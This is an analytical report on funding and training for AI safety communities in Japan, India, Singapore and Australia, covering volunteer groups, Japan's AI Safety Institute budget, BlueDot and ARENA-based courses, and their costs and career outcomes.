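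Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, agreed to fund the certificate up to the minimum. He was impressed by the group's regular study sessions and the conference it was organising. Another commenter gave $50 and a third offered $5. Some thought the valuation was too high for an investor to profit, and one asked how much credit Rogers could fairly claim for the group's success. Another pointed out that the project was an obvious candidate for an ordinary grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Rogers accepted that the format was a poor fit. He said he had been applying for a different grant and had ticked the box for a certificate because he saw no reason not to.

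Koskinen estimates that 24 to 48 trained researchers in Japan give up for lack of funding, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimate starts from a dozen of Koskinen's own contacts, with no dates and no account of what they did next. A loss of that size would be very large, since the country has only about 25 independent researchers now.

Multiplying the dozen by two to four is even less reliable. Koskinen had talked to roughly a third of the community, so the multiplication assumes that the rest know just as many leavers and that they are different people. AI Safety Tokyo regularly hears from foreign researchers passing through the city, so one of its directors has probably met an unusually large share of them. Independent researchers in London also run out of money, and without a comparison it is unclear whether Japan loses more of them. Koskinen has also spoken to dozens of people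 who say they would rather work in Japan than in America or London if they saw a realistic way to get funding. People often say this about places they like, and few of them have had to choose.

### One application for twenty people

Koskinen proposes a Japanese nonprofit for regranting, and volunteers have begun the paperwork. If 20 people each applied to five funders, they would write 100 applications. If each person applied once to the nonprofit, and it applied to the five funders for all of them, there would be 25 applications, 20 to the nonprofit and five from it.

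The arithmetic is right, but the saving is hypothetical because Koskinen's contacts submitted 20 to 25 applications in the whole year, about as many as the pooled scheme would require. Pooling would therefore save them little work, though it would let more funders see each project for roughly the same number of forms. An application for 20 people also takes longer to write than one for a single researcher, so the saving in hours would be smaller than the saving in forms.

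Pooling also concentrates the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every application has an independent 10% chance of success. Someone who applies alone to five funders has a 41% chance of at least one grant, and 20 such people would win about ten grants in total. If the nonprofit sends five applications with the same odds, there is a 59% chance that nobody gets anything. Pooling is better only if a pooled application is more likely to succeed than an individual one, or brings in much more money.

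A registered Japanese organisation might help volunteer groups get funding. It could send foreign funders one well-prepared proposal from people who know the applicants, and accept money that some individuals cannot. It could also give applicants feedback on vague plans, which large funders seldom have time to provide. Some of this no longer requires a Japanese organisation, since Lightcone Commons already lets one application reach several donors.

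The budget for staff looks small. Going by Koskinen's percentages, setting up the nonprofit and managing its applications would cost about $26,000 in the smaller plan and at most $42,000 in the larger one, both less than the cost of one post. For that money, somebody would have to judge the proposals of 20 colleagues in a community of about a hundred people, reject some of them, and write convincing applications to foreign foundations. A donor would want at least some of the judges to come from outside the groups that could benefit.

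### The government institute's $56 million

Japan's AI safety institute has far more money than all the volunteer groups together, and according to Koskinen the groups have tried and failed to get some of it. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 includes a total of ¥8.8 billion for the institute, or $56 million at about ¥157 to the dollar, according to the Cabinet Office's slides on strengthening it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). The previous year's supplementary budget gave it ¥380 million. The Cabinet Office's official table of AI measures in the 2025 supplementary budget, *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）*, does not list the institute separately but includes it in a larger item of ¥34.1 billion.

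Supplementary money is added to the regular budget, and the government need not repeat it. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* shows only ¥1.1 billion (about $7 million) for all AI governance in the regular budget for fiscal year 2026, though that total omits programmes whose AI spending officials could not separate out. Still, according to the April slides, the government has yet to arrange stable funding for the institute, so the $56 million is probably one-off funding rather than an annual budget.

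The government has also decided what the money is for. The slides list methods for testing whether AI output in Japanese is safe, guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, research on robots that work alongside people, and preparations for testing advanced models before release. The robot research goes to AIST, a national research institute for industrial technology. Most of the other work will probably go to companies. Under the trade ministry's plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (METI, 2026), the Cabinet Office sends money through the ministry to the agency that houses the AI Safety Institute, and the agency pays private companies under contract. In return, the ministry expects a guide, a risk-assessment tool, three datasets, an evaluation program and a certification scheme. The plan's stated aim is to increase private investment in AI.

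A volunteer group without employees could hardly deliver a certification scheme on a government schedule. Universities have a better chance of getting some money. A companion plan for robotics, METI's *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026), allows AIST to pay universities, companies and research institutes through contracts or joint research. Other state funding for safety follows a similar route. NEDO, a public funder of industrial research, commissioned AIST's *Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement*, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026.

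Koskinen also blames the institute's management, saying that many of its leaders keep executive jobs at large technology companies, that its reporting rules make small payments expensive to administer, and that many of its staff come through ordinary government channels and know little about AI safety. Koskinen is a disappointed applicant, but other sources support some of these impressions. The institute's overview, J-AISI (2026), confirms that its director is also an executive vice president of the insurance group Sompo Holdings. Ichikawa (2025) found that only two ministries had any AI expertise, that even theirs was limited, and that the Cabinet Office relied on short-term staff transfers, mostly from those two. The institute is expanding partly in the same way, with ministries lending it about 13 people for one or two years each.

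In its April slides, the Cabinet Office also concedes that the institute has been unable to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and has in effect only produced guides for companies. It attributes this to a shortage of staff and money. More of both may improve the testing, but it won't necessarily bring the institute closer to the volunteers' concerns. The institute's proposed purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. At a March 2026 meeting of the institute's industry working group, Cabinet Office official 齊藤 (2026, *AISIへの期待*) said that the emphasis was moving from safety towards security.

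Safety institutes can fund outside research if their governments want them to. The Cabinet Office slides mention a fund of about ¥3 billion, or $19 million, that the British and Canadian institutes announced in July 2025 for alignment research. A Japanese fund of the same size would cost about a third of the supplementary money. Persuading officials to set one up would take months of meetings. Koskinen knows people who would do that work for pay but nobody who would do it as a volunteer.

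### Whether strategy should come before money

Some of the institute's money already reaches people in the community as wages. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a reply to Koskinen, was written by an engineer at a Tokyo company that is building a test environment for advanced models under contract to the institute and the Cabinet Office. The engineer also teaches the ARENA curriculum to more than 20 students in Tokyo and does research with Shiba AI Lab, and is therefore criticizing a plan that would benefit their own colleagues.

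The engineer argues that Asian countries cannot match the United States or China in computing power or salaries, so each needs a "field strategy", a research niche that suits the country and that its experts can defend at international meetings. Singapore has chosen the verification of AI systems. Every six months, South Korea's institute tests every model in a national competition for Korean AI developers. In the Philippines, independent researchers advise legislators drafting an AI law. Japan, in the engineer's view, has nothing comparable, and India may have the same problem. The engineer says more money "won't change anything at all" in a country without a strategy, because a skilled researcher will not leave a good job for Tokyo without an ambitious problem to work on and a clear career path.

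The Cabinet Office slides give this complaint some support. They divide other countries' approaches into three types: Britain and the United States build their own capacity to test models, the European Union relies on law, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through open-source tools and research communities. Japan is to combine the best features of all three, which is almost the opposite of choosing a niche. The slides also record one comment that the institute should set priorities and another expressing concern that officials had nowhere to discuss Japan's international position. But the engineer goes too far in suggesting that Japan is missing from the international debate. Its institute leads joint testing in the international network of safety institutes, and even Koskinen credits it with establishing Japan as a neutral party in Asian discussions.

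The claim that strategy must come first is harder to support. Singapore had a strategy, but it also had a S$50 million public research grant and a philanthropic grant for its hub, so its success doesn't show whether the money or the strategy mattered more. The Philippines would be a better test if its groups achieved their influence with almost no money, but the reply doesn't give their budgets. Most of the reply's advice is also meant for ministries, and a volunteer group doesn't need a national research niche before it pays somebody to organise a course.

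The criticism is fair, though, as a question to the volunteers. Koskinen says how many researchers the groups could hire but not what they would study. If less than the full $2.1 million arrived, Koskinen would cut two research grants first to keep a range of approaches. That is a reasonable way to protect the organisations, but a funder deciding whether to pay 35 researchers would want to know more about the research.

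### A shortage of people's time

In 2025, after its second international conference, AI Safety Tokyo reported on Manifund that it lacked people with time and energy for big projects more than it lacked money. This seems to contradict Koskinen, who helps run the group, but the group added that money was also short in so far as it could buy people's time, and that with a full-time employee it could run training camps or manage research projects. Rogers had moved back to Britain in late 2024, and the remaining members had jobs, including Koskinen, who is a software engineer. Open Philanthropy had named the group on its website as an example of the kind of work it would like to fund, but had never given it a grant.

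The update also appealed to professors who could supervise doctoral students and to companies that were hiring, because many of AI Safety Tokyo's regular members wanted careers in AI safety but could not find openings in Japan. Donors cannot easily supply such positions. Most of the people the group reaches are mid-career professionals and academics, who care about job security. Short grants are of little use to them, though such grants could help a researcher who is already living on savings.

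Lack of money is therefore a good explanation for why independent researchers give up and why a group with an international conference still depends on work its members do in the evenings. It doesn't explain the rejected applications, because the groups lack money as a result of those rejections. A more plausible reason for the rejections is a shortage of time. People with full-time jobs can't easily spend 200 hours on an application or turn a general wish to do research into a detailed plan, and they can't reduce their working hours without a grant. The engineer's argument about strategy matters more once a funder has paid the first salaries and has to decide whether to renew them.

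A donor could test this by funding one organiser for two years, which would cost about $120,000 at Koskinen's rate, less than 6% of the estimated gap. The organiser could prepare applications, help researchers sharpen their plans and talk to the institute. If funders still rejected the applications and explained why, the groups would at least know whether to change their plans or look for other donors.

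## Introductory courses and study groups run by local cohorts

A study group takes about one evening a week to run, which volunteers can often spare even if they don't have 200 hours for a grant application. The readings are free online, and the group can meet in a borrowed room or on Zoom. Local groups in India and Japan have therefore managed to run introductory courses and study groups themselves, often with material written in Britain or France.

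### How a BlueDot course works

BlueDot's model grew out of a Cambridge reading group on technical papers. BlueDot co-founder Jamie Bernardi recalls in *How educational courses help build fields* that newcomers would fail to follow the discussion and not come back, while experienced members kept having to explain the same ideas. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, and Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student, wrote a curriculum to prepare people for the group. When the pandemic began, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied for the second round.

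Most newcomers now start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course that takes five days full time or five weeks part time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) In each of the five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours on Zoom with about eight peers and a facilitator. BlueDot runs groups across time zones and matches people by when they are free, so someone in Seoul doesn't have to join sessions held in the London evening.

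The facilitator mostly leads structured activities rather than lecturing. In think-pair-share, for example, participants consider a question alone, discuss it with a partner and then report to the group. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that participants said the discussions helped them understand the material, meet people and keep up with the reading. Preparation matters a lot in a group this small. A facilitator writing for BlueDot Impact in August 2026 used to let unprepared participants listen in silence, but now asks them to reschedule because listening in silence still disrupted the session and they often came unprepared again.

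In 2024 the alignment course ended with a project of about 20 hours. *AGI Strategy* ends with a personal plan instead, so local organisers who copy it and want a final project have to add one. People who can code may apply for a separate 30-hour project course with weekly mentoring, which BlueDot Impact recommends taking after its technical course.

### What a local organiser can change

Anyone can run a version of BlueDot Impact's courses without asking it for permission. *Running versions of our courses* (2026) allows organisers to adapt the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents, and to choose the facilitators, meeting place and pace. A group must advertise the course as its own, credit BlueDot for the material and avoid implying a partnership. It may give certificates for its own course "based on the BlueDot Impact curriculum", but not for completing a BlueDot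 course. Many of the readings belong to other people, so a group may need their permission to copy or translate them.

BlueDot publishes its facilitator training materials and most of its software, but it doesn't train local facilitators or host the software for them. Jones says BlueDot considered opening its learning platform to local groups' own versions of the curriculum, but decided its small team could not support all the changes the groups wanted. Groups that keep the standard readings can still track their progress on BlueDot's site. Groups that change them may have to use shared documents and online forms instead, which gives busy volunteers a practical reason to keep the standard curriculum.

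BlueDot offers small grants for a venue, snacks or a stipend, and asks organisers to report how many people finished and whether any stood out, so that it can connect promising people with opportunities. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes its own course as "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and says staff look for high-potential participants and introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship leads. An organiser in Delhi who passes on her best student's name may help that student greatly, but may also lose the person most likely to run the course next year.

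### What the curriculum assumes

In September 2026, the outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course began with the race to build AGI and what drives AI progress. It then covered three ways advanced AI could cause great harm: people losing control of it, authoritarian governments using it, and someone using it to make biological weapons. The last two units covered strategies for the transition to AGI and how participants could contribute.

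The outline changes quickly. In March, BlueDot Impact's *Start Contributing* showed a version with four different options for studying harm: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over more of what society does), pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. A local group that copied the March version for an autumn course would have been teaching an outline BlueDot had already replaced.

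Both versions are based on the assumption that catastrophic risks are the most important. BlueDot wants participants to adopt that view. Jones considered it a common failure of the 2024 course that participants didn't grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. Neither version has a unit devoted to fraud, discrimination or poor performance in Indian languages, although an Indian official is more likely to deal with these problems this year than with catastrophic risks.

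The course also concentrates on the institutions that build the most capable models and the governments that could restrain them, most of which are American. In 2024, some participants and a facilitator complained that discussions in the governance session became centred on the United States, or that Russia was assumed to be a bad actor. No heading in the current outline covers what a country such as Japan or India could do, so a facilitator in Tokyo would have to add that material.

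The assumptions about careers are the most visible. BlueDot Impact estimates in *Startup studio* that about 2,000 people work full time on AI safety and argues that the field needs 100,000 by 2030. The course page names 25 employers of alumni, all with headquarters in North America or Europe, though some have offices in Asia. But a participant in Tokyo who finishes the course planning to change careers will find that the local volunteer groups have funding for only about 2.5 full-time posts.

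Bernardi accepts that a curriculum frames a field's problems as its writers see them, but argues that this also helps critics see what they disagree with. That is a good defence of publishing a curriculum. The current course also includes a session on objections and asks participants for their own assessment. Its focus on catastrophe isn't parochial in itself, because a model that escapes human control would be as dangerous to people in Chennai as in California. The course's omissions matter more for someone who wants to know what to do next without leaving Chennai.

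### Three courses in India

Students at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi planned one of the closest adaptations of BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course. AISCF IIT Delhi's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* was an introductory course, despite its name, and began in August 2023. BlueDot advised the organisers and hosted their web page. The weekly topics came from BlueDot's course and included reward misspecification (training a system to pursue something other than what its designers want) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check).

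The organisers changed the setting more than the content. They planned to meet on campus, hand out printed readings a week ahead, pause for exams, and hold dinners and hackathons. They split students into three groups of 8 to 10 by machine learning experience, so that a doctoral student wouldn't need to hear neural networks explained. The last week offered a choice between governance and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. By 2024, according to a comment on Bernardi's essay, BlueDot had dropped agent foundations from its course.

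Axiom Futures' *Announcing open applications for the AI Safety Careers Course India 2024!* advertised a course mainly for Indians at home and abroad, including students and young professionals in economics, law and public policy as well as technical subjects. Participants would complete a module each week and discuss it in a seminar, with an optional applied project. Impact Academy, which runs the Global AI Safety Fellowship, incubated Axiom Futures.

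AI Safety India had the most ambitious plan. Its beginners' course, *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program)*, was the first of three phases leading to an in-person fellowship and published papers. AI Safety India asked participants for 6 to 10 hours a week, about twice the weekly reading at IIT Delhi. According to Raj's funding proposal, the course used the AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), and added weekly coding exercises and a supervised project because existing introductions seldom taught people to apply the theory.

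| | IIT Delhi | Axiom Futures | AI Safety India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Planned length | 8 weeks | 8–10 weeks | 8 weeks, then a 2-week project |
| Participants | Students at the institute | Mainly Indians, in India or abroad | Beginners in any country |
| Format | In person, in three ability groups | Weekly modules and seminars | Online groups of 5–10 |
| Planned places | 24–30 | Not announced | More than 100 |

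CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists the AI Safety India course as completed, so the volunteers ran it even though their appeal on Manifund raised nothing. Unlike BlueDot, CeSIA also offers local groups certificates that carry its name. Using a French textbook made the Indian course less dependent on BlueDot, but Raj had taken three BlueDot courses and planned to recruit facilitators from people who had completed these or similar programmes.

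The minimum that Raj requested for the course works out at $67 for each of 100 participants, and the full target at $342. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* puts the cost of its course that year at about £440 per student, or roughly $540 at the time. The $67 figure depends on everyone working unpaid. The full target included $9,000 for facilitators, who would lead 10 to 20 groups of 5 to 10 people. At three hours a week for ten weeks, that comes to $15 to $30 an hour for each group. An in-person fellowship would be much harder to run on unpaid work, since it needs rooms, living expenses and experienced mentors.

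### Study groups in Japan, Singapore and South Korea

AI Safety Tokyo holds its study sessions in English and directs people who would prefer Japanese to ALIGN. Masayuki Nagai of Effective Altruism Japan, who is also a member of AI Safety Tokyo, was hosting an online Alignment 101/201 group in Japanese by early 2024. The group's name matches the introductory and follow-on curricula that Ngo wrote, so members could discuss much the same ideas as a BlueDot cohort without using a second language. The only public record of the group is a sentence in AI Safety Tokyo's funding proposal, which doesn't give attendance.

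More recently, Koskinen counted about 25 part-time volunteers in Japan's smaller groups. The volunteers' work includes facilitating BlueDot courses, running student chapters and translating. The groups want to hold more and larger events but find the marketing too time-consuming, and their members have mixed levels of English and Japanese.

The main evidence for Singapore is a meet-up that BlueDot held with the Singapore AI Safety Hub. It was partly for BlueDot course alumni, so some people in the city had evidently studied online. The invitation advised beginners to take a short self-paced course before coming. The student group at Singapore Management University would be a natural host for a regular cohort, but there is no published syllabus or attendance record to show that it has run one. In South Korea, no university or independent group appears to have advertised a BlueDot-style cohort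 in English, though one that recruited only in Korean would be easy to miss.

AI Safety Collab, a shared course that local groups run together using the Atlas, had 234 participants in 2025. Nine of them were in Bengaluru, making it the fifth-largest location after London, Paris, Berlin and Moscow, according to AIS Collab Germany. None of the 15 cities in its list is in Japan, South Korea or Singapore, but those cities account for only 122 participants, so the other 112 could include a few from any of the three countries.

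### AI Safety Tokyo's attendance and change of leadership

AI Safety Tokyo is the easiest local group to assess because it published its attendance figures. In its first year it held 47 weekly sessions, with between 4 and 13 people at each and an average of 7. Of the 52 people who came, 31 came more than once. The average implies about 329 attendances in total, so excluding the 21 people who came once, the other 31 attended about ten sessions each. This is an impressive result for an unpaid group that Rogers started in a city where he knew of nobody else working on AI safety.

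The career results are weaker. Rogers reported that the group had turned at least four mid-career academics and professionals into highly engaged effective altruists, and wrote of "actual career changes" among its members. One of the four was working closely with ALIGN. Another had facilitated a BlueDot governance course and was starting an organisation to share safety practices among AI companies. The other two were still investigating a move into safety research and looking for engineering jobs at large AI laboratories. Rogers doesn't mention a salary for any of them.

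By its 2025 update, the group had attracted another 54 people, 16 of whom came more than once. It counted 52 repeat attendees in total. The 31 from the first year and these 16 make 47, so the other five presumably came once in the first year and returned later. About 30% of the new people came back, compared with 60% in the first year, but the later figure was bound to be lower because monthly meetings gave people fewer chances to return, and the newest had hardly had any. Average attendance was still 7. The group also had 13 regulars, who had attended at least two of the last three seminars. They alone account for at least 26 attendances, or almost nine per seminar, so recent sessions were a little larger than usual.

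The group has also kept up its monthly seminars since its founder returned to Britain in late 2024, and in 2026 it had six board members. It helped that the group had no rent or salaries to pay and that people other than Rogers could lead discussions. Harold Godsoe, a technology lawyer, led the session on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and an associate professor at the University of Tokyo led another on whether language models form an accurate picture of the world.

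The group survived but became less active. Twelve sessions a year with seven people each make 84 attendances, about a quarter of the first year's total. Rogers's departure may not explain much of this decline, because descriptions of some sessions from 2024 suggest that the group had begun to meet monthly before he left.

The group chooses each topic as it goes, unlike cohorts that follow a fixed syllabus. It discussed Japan's AI Promotion Act soon after the law passed, and invited Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN to present a paper he wrote with Takahashi. Most of its other readings come from Western laboratories and authors that a BlueDot course might also use. The format suits professionals who want to keep up with new research, but it doesn't give beginners an ordered introduction.

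Rogers's highest hope was for the group to become Asia's AI safety hub, "finding talent and funnelling it to where it can do the most good". By that standard, a member who left for a job in London would count as a success. The group later appealed for jobs and doctoral supervisors in Japan, which suggests that many members would rather stay.

### What the career figures can show

BlueDot's evaluation of its 2022 course is much more detailed than anything from the local groups. Staff used a survey and public profiles such as LinkedIn to compare people's applications with what they were doing in early 2024. Of the 342 people offered a place, 18 were already working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. Two years later, 123 were working on it more or less full time.

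The course cost about £1,400 for each of the 105 changes, but BlueDot doesn't claim that it caused them all. BlueDot found that 85 of the 105 people had already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and says the course helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would be doing something else if they hadn't taken the course. Counting only those 20 raises the cost to about £7,500 each. That would still be cheap, but the estimate depends on BlueDot's own reading of old career plans and survey answers.

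The evaluation has no comparison group. AI safety grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so people who wanted to enter the field would have found more openings even without a course. BlueDot turned down 108 applicants in 2022 and could have looked them up in the same way. If, hypothetically, 20% of them had also moved into AI safety, compared with 31% of those offered a place, the difference would be 11 percentage points, or about 37 people instead of 105. Even 37 would probably overstate the course's effect, because BlueDot presumably chose the stronger applicants. Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out would be fairer, but a small course would have too few of either for a precise estimate.

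The latest figures are larger but less informative. According to its course page, BlueDot Impact has trained 12,000 people. It also advertises that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. The 25% figure also excludes people who didn't finish the course. In the June 2024 alignment course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project, up from 36% in the previous round. If two-thirds of participants finished a course and a quarter of those found such a role, about 17% of the people who started would have found one.

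There is no current figure for BlueDot Impact's cost per student. BlueDot has raised $71 million, including a three-year grant of $25.6 million listed by Good Ventures, but the money also pays for in-person programmes and $12.6 million in grants to other people. BlueDot doesn't break down its enrolment or career figures by country, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 12,000 people live in India, or whether the Indians among them who found jobs had to move.

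Participants' own reports can show which session confused people or how somebody heard about a job, but they are much less reliable on what would have happened without the course, especially when few people reply. AIS Collab Germany reported that about half of its participants in winter 2023 would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. Only about 18 of the 63 participants answered the survey, so this was around nine people, or 14% of everyone who attended. The following summer's figure was 25% of about eight replies, or two people.

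Bernardi concedes that course organisers can never fully know their effect, because the people who sign up are already interested. A small local group can't solve this with statistics, but it can record what each person does and plans when they join, then check two years later where they live and who employs them. One volunteer could do this in about an afternoon for the roughly 30 students IIT Delhi planned to teach in 2023.

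## Part-time technical training in Asian cities

A discussion course can explain why people worry about advanced AI, but technical research jobs usually also require the ability to train a model, examine how it works and test it. Volunteers find these skills much harder to teach because the exercises need computing power and a teacher who has done them before, and a beginner working alone can get stuck for days. TARA, the main attempt to teach these skills part-time in Asian cities, uses exercises from ARENA in London.

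### What ARENA teaches

ARENA's participants spend most of their five weeks writing code in pairs. They start with basic neural networks, then build a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, and study its internal workings. One method they use is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. In the reinforcement learning week, they train programs by rewarding good actions, first in simple simulated environments and then with language models, where the reward is based on human preferences. The evaluations week covers what harm a model might do and how to test for it. Participants write test questions and build AI agents, using software from the British government's institute.

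After the course that ended in June 2026, ARENA asked its 26 participants how long they would have needed to learn each part equally well on their own.

| Week | Subject | Estimated time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural network fundamentals | 2.6 weeks |
| 2 | Transformers and interpretability | 2.4 weeks |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | 3.3 weeks |
| 4 | Evaluations | 1.3 weeks |
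| 5 | Final project | Not estimated |

The estimates add up to 9.6 weeks of study for four weeks of teaching. They are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course, and one participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed.

Places at ARENA are scarce, with 571 applications for its mid-2026 course. In spring 2025, when TARA was running its pilot in Australia, ARENA had about 350 applications and 28 participants, some of them from India and Singapore. Some participants in the mid-2026 course also came from India, but ARENA did not list Japan or South Korea for either course.

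ARENA's exercises are open to everybody. In early 2026 ARENA finished its largest curriculum expansion so far, which included a new chapter on alignment science, and moved all the material to a website meant partly for outside programmes. A course in Tokyo can use the new material without writing its own, but as the curriculum grows, a part-time course can cover a smaller share of it.

### How TARA fits the course into 14 Saturdays

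TARA's pilot ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. According to TARA's report, sessions went from 9:30 to 5:00 and began with an hour's lecture. Participants then worked through the exercises with a different partner each week. Dan Wilhelm, the only teaching assistant, taught both cities remotely. Participants also studied for almost three and a half hours during the week, about as long as the organisers had planned.

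Each Saturday covered roughly one day of ARENA, so the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. Participants spent the last three weeks of the pilot on individual projects, which left about 11 Saturdays for material that takes 20 days in London. The organisers dropped reinforcement learning, and several participants said they missed it. This was a significant loss because ARENA's participants consistently rate it as one of the hardest parts to learn alone. TARA restored it for 2026 without lengthening the course, so other subjects presumably got less time.

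Part-time groups that meet on Saturdays in a borrowed room also lack the contact with other researchers that a shared office provides. ARENA takes place at LISA, the shared office in London, and its participants often say they learned most about the field over lunch with researchers from other organisations. TARA's organisers concede that they gave people too little help after the course and should have introduced them to more researchers and organisations. Some participants also found that working with a much stronger or weaker partner slowed them down.

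TARA estimates that its format keeps at least 70% of the quality of residential training. This is hard to check because TARA and ARENA, a residential programme, ask different survey questions. ARENA has participants rate their skills before and after the course, whereas TARA asked each week whether they could explain the material to a newcomer. Most TARA participants were moderately to very confident that they could. They struggled most with the week on OthelloGPT, a small network, trained on the board game Othello, that researchers use to practise interpretability.

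The completion rate is better evidence for the format. TARA admitted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. On average, the finishers estimated that they would have had a 42% chance of completing the ARENA curriculum on their own. A deposit probably helped too. Each participant paid A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project.

### What the pilot cost

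TARA spent A$18,880 on the pilot, or A$899 for each person admitted and about A$994 for each person who finished. At the exchange rate implied by its original budget, those per-person costs are roughly US$590 and US$650. One more participant would have cost A$382, since the largest expenses were fixed. With 26 participants and the same fixed costs, the average cost per participant would have fallen to about A$800.

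These figures exclude most of the organisers' work, which was either voluntary or funded by other grants, and both venues were free. One organiser still expects the format to be 5 to 15 times cheaper than a residential fellowship, compared with more than 20 times in the pilot. Taken literally, those ratios imply a full cost of at least A$1,200 to A$3,600 per participant.

Teaching has also become more expensive. For the second round of 2026, TARA (2026) offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week over 14 weeks. That comes to A$14,560 per teacher, more than three-quarters of the cost of the entire pilot. If each teacher has about 26 participants, as TARA planned for the first round, teaching costs A$560 per participant, excluding lunch and computing time. This is still cheap for a technical course of this length, but a group in Delhi that budgeted A$899 per participant would run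 short unless it found free rooms and unpaid organisers.

### What happened to the 2025 graduates

TARA's advertised success rate of 60%, based on 9 of 15 graduates, leaves out the other four finishers.

| Group counted | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 graduates tracked | 9 | 60% |
| All 19 finishers, if none of the other four succeeded | 9 | 47% |
| All 19 finishers, if all of the other four succeeded | 13 | 68% |
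| All 21 people admitted, if nobody else succeeded | 9 | 43% |

People with good news are more likely to answer a survey, so the true share of finishers is probably below 60%. Even if the 15 were a fair sample, the group is so small that the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

The figure also counts both fellowships of a few months and AI safety roles, whereas Kyriacos's original proposal aimed for more than half of participants to move into roles within 12 months. TARA's follow-up after six months found that 29% had won places on further fellowships, such as SPAR and LASR, and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. TARA did not publish the number of people behind those percentages. If nobody was in both groups, the total is 58%, so most of the successes had come by then and only about half of them were jobs. Some of those jobs were part-time. By the end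 of the course, three participants had got part-time roles through their projects.

It is unknown how many of the nine would have found something anyway. TARA selected people with strong programming skills who were willing to give up 14 Saturdays, and some of them already did machine learning research at universities. The 25 applicants it turned down would make a rough comparison group, but TARA has not published what happened to them. Its advertisements are less reliable than its report. In the report, 15 of 19 finishers, or 79%, were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, but the announcement for 2026 gives this figure as 89%.

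The bigger problem with applying these results to Asia is that all of these people lived in Australia. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, noted when he funded the pilot that Australians can get work visas for the United States and Britain fairly easily. The American visa he mentioned, the E-3, is only for Australians. An engineer in Hyderabad could do the exercises equally well and still have far more trouble taking a job in Berkeley. Her local job market is also different, so the Australian results are a poor guide to her chances at home or abroad.

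### Expansion to Tokyo, Singapore and India

TARA's first round of 2026 was due to run from 7 March to 13 June. TARA wanted groups in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Singapore, Manila, Taipei and Tokyo, depending on demand. Shortly before the start, nine places were still open and Taipei was no longer on the list. TARA planned for each teacher to cover two cities online, so the course did not need a qualified teacher in Tokyo or Singapore.

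There is good evidence that the Tokyo group met. Koskinen lists TARA Tokyo among Japan's active organisations and reports that the community has run the ARENA curriculum. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* is by an engineer who may be teaching the same group. If so, the group's 20-odd students made up over a quarter of the roughly 75 people TARA had accepted. Singapore's group probably met too, since TARA had accepted people there and was looking for more days before the course began, but nobody has published an account of it.

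For the second round, TARA added Hong Kong, Auckland, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad to its list of possible cities and brought back Taipei. The same engineer now also teaches ARENA in Taipei and Hong Kong, without naming TARA, which suggests that both groups went ahead. TARA invited applications from teachers who could work in Indian time zones, so its plan for India was serious, but no public source confirms that a group met in any of the three Indian cities. Teachers could apply until 8 August, so a 14-week course could hardly have finished before mid-November.

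TARA has not published separate results for 2026. In July it advertised that 95% of participants were very or extremely satisfied with how it ran the programme. The figure for the pilot was 100%, so the new one probably includes people from the first round of 2026. If so, participants remained happy as the course spread to more cities. A funder deciding whether to pay for Bangalore would care more about how many people in Tokyo and Singapore finished, and what they did next.

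### A full-time camp proposed in Singapore

In 2025 Jonathan Ng and colleagues proposed a full-time alternative for Singapore, originally called STARA. It would have run from 2 to 27 June, during the university holidays. They requested $15,303.82 on Manifund for 12 places, or about $1,275 each. They planned to use SASH's rooms and teach ARENA's material on transformers, interpretability and evaluations, but not reinforcement learning, which TARA's pilot also left out.

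| | TARA pilot | STARA proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Sydney and Melbourne | Singapore |
| Format | 14 Saturdays | 4 weeks, full time |
| Places | 21 | 12 |
| Teaching | One remote assistant | Mainly in person |
| Cost per place | About $590 | About $1,275 |
| Main costs left out | Organisers' pay, venues | Organisers' pay, stipends, catered food |

The camp would have cost about twice as much per place, but participants would have had about 20 days together instead of 14, and an in-person teacher. It would also have excluded most people with jobs. The organisers worried that participants might drop out without stipends.

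Kidd noticed that parts of the proposal, including its performance targets, repeated TARA's application without credit. Ng apologised, acknowledged the source and, at Kyriacos's suggestion, changed the name to RECAP. The episode did little harm, and it shows how easily a local group can borrow a programme's design as well as its syllabus. Chris Leong, an adviser to the Australian group behind TARA, worried that plenty of people would like a free machine learning course, and that an organiser who can't tell which of them care about safety may end up training engineers for ordinary AI companies.

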